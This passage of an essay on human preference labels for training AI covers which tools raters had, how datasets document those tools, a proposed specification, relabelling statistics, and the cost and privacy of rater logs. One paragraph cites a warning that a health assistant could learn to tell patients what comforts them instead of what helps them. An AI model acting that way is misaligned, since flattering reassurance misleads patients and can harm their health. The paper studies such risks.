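The rule works well for tone. Coyne would give designers the final say on style because the product is theirs, though users' reactions can still inform them. The rule also works for the dose of a medicine and for whether a script crashes on an empty list. For a web page, programmers can judge the code while users judge the result, so a security hole no longer goes unnoticed because the page looks good.

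Contested political questions are harder, such as Coyne's example of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The result is a matter of fact, but Coyne assigns the choice between answering and refusing to a body with authority because either raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Under the mixed rule, fact-checkers would check the result and a panel would decide whether the chatbot should refuse. If the panel votes for refusal, users never receive the checked fact, so the panel has in effect overruled the fact-checkers.

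### Parts that cannot be separated

Even when raters can judge the parts separately, somebody has to combine them. Suppose answer A leads B by 1 on liking but trails by 2 on accuracy, and the reward gives accuracy a weight of w and liking a weight of 1 − w. A's overall lead is (1 − w) − 2w, or 1 − 3w, so A wins if w is less than a third. Coyne leaves open how to set such weights, but points out that any single reward contains them implicitly, and that the three roles apply to this choice too. The designers could set w themselves or let a representative panel decide.

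Sometimes no weight will work, because the value of one part of a response depends on another. Suppose a confident tone is worth 1 when a medical claim is right and −1 when it is wrong, while a cautious tone is worth 0 either way. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, raters who judge tone without tools will value confidence at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Specialists mark each claim true or false, whatever its tone. Adding the two labels therefore rewards confidence by the same amount on every claim, even when the chatbot has only a 40% chance of being right and confidence is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average.

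Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients at the time, at the expense of what helps them later. Separate labels for comfort and accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because the same reassurance that is welcome to a patient with a harmless lump is dangerous to one who needs a biopsy. For such answers, the same rater has to see both the wording and the fact-check result. The developer then gets an informed preference of the kind Harsanyi described, but doesn't learn how the rater would have reacted without the fact-check.

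## What to record and report about a rater's tools

Once a developer has decided whose judgment the labels should record, anyone who later uses the data needs to know which tools the raters had. The wording of the question seldom shows this. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic asked their raters for "helpful" and "harmless" answers, and a rater could have followed that instruction with or without looking up a doubtful date.

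### What dataset descriptions disclose

Later projects have been more specific about tools, but they differ in which details they give. The table compares five of them. The newest, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), had 51 lawyers judge legal work written by AI.

| Dataset | What raters had | What the rules said | What we know about use and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | References chosen by the model | Raters need not do their own research | About ten minutes per comparison |
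| GopherCite (2022) | One quotation and the page's title | No Google Search; treat Wikipedia as correct | Comments suggest that some raters passed claims they knew to be false |
| Search Arena (2025) | Links to the pages the model cited | Opening the links was optional | No figure for how many voters opened them |
| BigCodeArena (2025) | Two running programs and their code | Both programs had to finish before the vote | 72% of recorded sessions in a program's interface lasted 30 seconds or less |
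| JudgmentBench (2026) | Reference documents and a text search | Spend no more than 20 minutes per judgment | Median of 1.9 minutes per comparison |

A description of a rater's tools is hard to use if it doesn't say whether each tool was required, allowed or forbidden. GopherCite's raters were not allowed to use Google, while Skywork's annotators had to search for facts. WebGPT's instructions fall between the two, and some of its raters may have searched anyway. The general notes for JudgmentBench's lawyers mention neither web search nor AI help, so a lawyer who checked a statute online and one who relied on memory would both have followed them.

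The last column matters because raters don't always follow the rules or use what is on the screen. Experiments on false news have recorded much more of this behaviour. Aslett's team logged search terms and results, and Resnick's collected the links that raters relied on, so recording what raters do with a search engine is feasible.

### Guideline time and working time

JudgmentBench reports time well because it gives both the guideline and the hours worked. It has 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a warrant agreement to favour the client. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality. Lawyers either compared answers in pairs or scored them one at a time against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. They made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores in a total of 242 hours and 15 minutes, or just under five minutes per judgment.

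Lawyers were told to try not to exceed 20 minutes, even if they felt a precise answer needed longer. Few came close to that limit. The median was 4.7 minutes for a rubric score and 1.9 minutes for a comparison, so a report that gave only the guideline would have suggested that a typical comparison took about ten times as long as it did. Some tasks came with documents of more than 100 pages, which lawyers could skim or search. A lawyer could not read much of such a document in two minutes, but may have read it during the first of a task's three comparisons.

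Recorded time also includes breaks. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records longer than 30 minutes from the total time but kept their labels. The longest, at 3,244 minutes (54 hours), can't have been continuous work, but a record of 31 minutes could be. Counting each of the 56 as 30 minutes would increase the total by 28 hours, or about 12%. Other datasets may handle idle time differently, so a reported average needs a note on which records it leaves out.

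If researchers record how long each judgment took, they can check whether slower judgments differ from faster ones. Lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order of quality in 64.9% of evaluations that took less than the median time and in 70.8% of the rest. As with the crowd workers who matched names to web pages, this is a correlation, so a developer can't infer from it what a longer time limit would achieve.

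The "intended order" is JudgmentBench's gold label, and how the researchers made it affects what these percentages mean. They told Claude to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level and counted the answer with the higher setting as better. In 99.3% of comparisons, that answer was also the longer one. To test the effect of length, the researchers generated a longer version of the answer with the lower setting for 300 comparisons and had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. Their preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so the drop may not be due to length bias alone. But a reader who didn't know how the gold labels were made would take agreement with them as a measure of the lawyers' accuracy.

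### Fields in existing standards

Researchers have published several templates for describing datasets and human evaluations. These cover question wording well and time limits to some extent, but none of the fields described here is specifically for the outside tools a rater used.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of documentation questions for crowdsourced data, includes one about the precise instructions annotators received. In *HEDS 3.0*, the current version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, Belz and Thomson (2024) ask researchers to report the exact text evaluators see during each judgment and the definition of the quality they are judging. Researchers must also classify that quality by whether evaluators judge an output on its own, against the input, or against something external such as a knowledge base. This classification describes the quality being judged and doesn't record which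 sources evaluators were allowed to use. Two teams could both tick "external" for factual accuracy even if one gave its evaluators Wikipedia and the other had them rely on memory.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) also has boxes for a time limit on each judgment and a requirement to finish in one sitting, and the current version adds one for a limit on the whole evaluation. Neither version's section on experimental design has a field for the time evaluators took. Under the 2021 version, researchers didn't have to describe working conditions if evaluators chose where to work, although those evaluators are the most likely to have a search engine or chatbot open in another tab. The current version has researchers describe any conditions they didn't hold constant, so a careful team could report tools there, but nothing on the form prompts them to.

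The most useful question about sources that change comes from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which asks creators whose datasets rely on external resources, such as websites, whether those resources will stay constant and whether an archived copy exists. The question is about material that the dataset links to, but it applies equally well to pages that raters consulted, since a label of "inaccurate" may be based on a mistake that the page's publisher has since corrected.

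McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, list what to document about a dataset, including annotators' training, the dates of annotation, and links to the guidelines and to a description of the annotation process. That description should cover any automated process that produces annotations. This clearly includes an AI system that labels items, but it might not include one that only shows a rater some quotations. They also advise dataset creators to say explicitly when something is unknown. A blank field for AI help could mean that raters had none or that nobody checked.

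Differences in tools also affect comparisons between people and AI systems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report statistics on human performance and any differences between the model's test and the human one. For example, a developer should report if the model could run code and the people could not.

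### A specification for the rater's toolset

The specification in the next table is a new proposal. It takes the question, the time limit and the dating of external sources from the templates above, and adds fields for tools and their use. For each field, the middle column gives one way labels can differ if that field is missing. The last column gives example entries for an invented rater who chose answer B to the teacher's question.

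| Field | Why labels can differ without it | Entry for one label |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | One rater reports which answer was nicer to read, another which one to recommend | "Which answer should this teacher receive?" |
| Tools allowed, required and forbidden | Search alone favours A; a calculator alone favours B | Search, calculator and code execution required; no chatbot except the assistant below |
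| Permitted sources and search date | Wikipedia may lack a fact that another site has, and pages change | Any website; 3 March 2026 |
| AI model and what it displayed | Raters may adopt a wrong verdict but see through a poor quotation | Search assistant, version 2.1; quotations without verdicts |
| Time limit | In one minute a rater may notice A's tone but not its faults | 15 minutes |
| Time spent | With the same limit, one rater stops after a minute and another after twelve | 9 minutes, excluding breaks |
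| Tools actually used | A rater may run the script but never try an empty list | Opened one history of the bank; calculated compound interest; ran both scripts on an ordinary list and an empty one |
| Origin of gold labels | A gold label made without search may count a correct rater as wrong | Date: A. Sum and script: B. Sources: bank records, a calculation and test runs. Overall choice: none |

The gold label has no entry for the overall choice because the checks can't determine how much each fault matters to a teacher. Recording an overall choice would present somebody's priorities as a fact.

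Most of these entries are the same for a whole dataset, so a developer needs to write them only once. The time spent and the tools used belong with each label, because without them a developer can't give a reward model the toolset as an input. A dataset-wide statement that "raters could use a calculator" isn't enough, because some raters won't have used one.

The entry for the AI model needs a version as well as a name, because a company may update its assistant halfway through a project, and the later labels will then reflect different advice. It is just as important to record what the assistant showed raters, because "AI-assisted" alone would cover both the Google DeepMind raters who saw quotations and those who also saw verdicts.

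### Relabelling a sample

Existing datasets can't be documented in this much detail after the fact, but a developer can still estimate how much the raters' tools mattered. The developer draws a random sample, has new raters label it with a richer toolset, and counts how many labels flip from one answer to the other. Suppose 30 of 200 labels flip. The flip rate is 15%, with a 95% interval of

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

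or roughly 10% to 20%. In a dataset of 20,000 comparisons, the richer toolset would therefore change somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 labels.

The average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the sample has 50 items of each of four types. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the formula above when counts are small.

| Task | Flips | Flip rate | 95% interval |
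|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 12 of 50 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| Code | 11 of 50 | 22% | 13% to 35% |
| Arithmetic | 5 of 50 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| Tone and style | 2 of 50 | 4% | 1% to 13% |

Given these results, a developer could reasonably pay for tools on factual questions but not on items about tone. The sample is too small to establish whether tools matter more for factual questions than for arithmetic. If the full dataset has a different mix of tasks, the developer also has to weight each task type's flip rate by its share of that dataset. If 70% of items were about tone and 10% were of each of the other three types, the overall flip rate would be 8.4% instead of 15%.

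The calculation treats each flip as independent, but one unusually thorough or careless rater can affect many items. JudgmentBench's repeat test had this problem because its 300 comparisons came from only 12 lawyers. Preference for the "excellent" answer fell by 26.7 points, and Yang and colleagues give an interval of about 11 to 41 points after allowing for differences between lawyers. Treating all 300 comparisons as independent would have made the interval roughly half as wide. In the relabelling example, if ten raters each handled 20 items and each rater's flips were slightly correlated (0.05), the interval would widen to about 8% to 22%. Spreading the items over more raters is an easy way to reduce this effect.

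Some labels would also flip if new raters used the original tools, because people disagree. To correct for this, researchers can also relabel the items with the original toolset and subtract that flip rate. If 16 of 200 labels flipped in this control group, the tools would account for an extra 7 points, with an interval of about 1 to 13 if the two groups were separate samples. Subtraction can badly understate a tool's effect when the original labels are noisy. In the earlier lookup example, the difference would be only two points, although the lookup made almost every label correct.

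A second label made with the richer tools solves this, because it shows how well raters with those tools agree with each other. I would collect three new labels for each sampled item, one with the original tools and two with the richer ones, each from a different person. I would collect all three in the same period because raters improve with practice, as DeepMind's raters did even without AI help.

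The direction of the flips also matters. If the tools made no difference, labels would be as likely to move from the longer answer to the shorter one as the other way. Suppose 26 of the 30 flips go from longer to shorter. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 samples, so the original raters probably shared a preference for longer answers that checking removed.

A label can flip because a search misled the rater or because the tools changed the question the rater was answering, so a flip rate is not an error rate. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by showing the original raters what the tools found and asking whether they stand by their labels.

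### Cost, privacy and gaming

The small sample limits the cost of collecting three extra labels per item. If a label takes two minutes with the original tools and ten minutes with the richer ones, each item needs 22 minutes, and 200 items need about 73 hours. That would cost about $1,500 at $20 an hour, or about $9,200 with lawyers at $125 an hour, the rate at which Yang and colleagues valued most of their annotators' time. Relabelling all 20,000 comparisons once with the richer tools would take more than 3,300 hours.

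Filling in the specification costs less money but still takes effort. Gebru and colleagues expect companies to write datasheets only if the work fits into what their teams already do. Annotation software could remove most of the burden by recording time and tool use automatically. Gebru and colleagues don't want the whole datasheet automated, though, because writing it by hand makes creators reflect on their choices. The reasons for allowing or forbidding a tool seem worth writing by hand even if software fills in the rest. Companies may also hesitate because a datasheet can reveal proprietary information or expose them to legal risk. A vendor's rating protocol is part of what it sells, but stating that raters had a search engine and took four minutes on average reveals very little of it.

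Privacy is a stronger objection to detailed logs. A rater's searches can reveal an illness or a political opinion, especially if the software records activity in a personal browser. *CrowdWorkSheets* advises dataset creators to consider the privacy risks of collecting personal information and to tell annotators enough to decide whether to accept the work. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing demographic information for the dataset as a whole, and as ranges when the group is small. A developer could provide a separate work browser, keep the full search history private for audits, and publish only which tools a rater used for each label and for how long. These details could still identify someone in a small group of specialists if the dataset also listed each person's experience and field, so the developer shouldn't publish both with the labels.

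Logs can also change the behaviour they record. If pay depends on opening a source, raters will open one and ignore it. If pay depends on time, they can leave the page open while they do something else. Logs are more trustworthy when pay doesn't depend on them, but then the developer needs another way to encourage careful work. Logs also miss any chatbot the rater uses on their phone.

One option is to mix in questions with known answers, called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model this as a game in which the company can't see how much effort a rater makes and the rater adjusts that effort to the payment scheme. In an ordinary statistical test, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the number of questions n grows. When raters respond strategically,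 the shortfall shrinks only at a rate of 1/√(n log n). Increasing the number of golden questions from 100 to 400 would therefore cut it to a little under half. The theory implies that golden questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary items, since raters who can spot them will make an effort only on those questions.

How certain raters can be of an answer depends on their tools. A question about the Savings Bank's opening year is a fair test for raters with search, but for those without it, it mostly tests what they happen to know. Golden questions can also check whether raters use their tools, without anyone having to watch them. For instance, a developer could include pairs like the teacher's savings question, in which one answer uses simple interest by mistake. Raters who repeatedly choose that answer are probably not using the calculator properly, whatever the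 log records.
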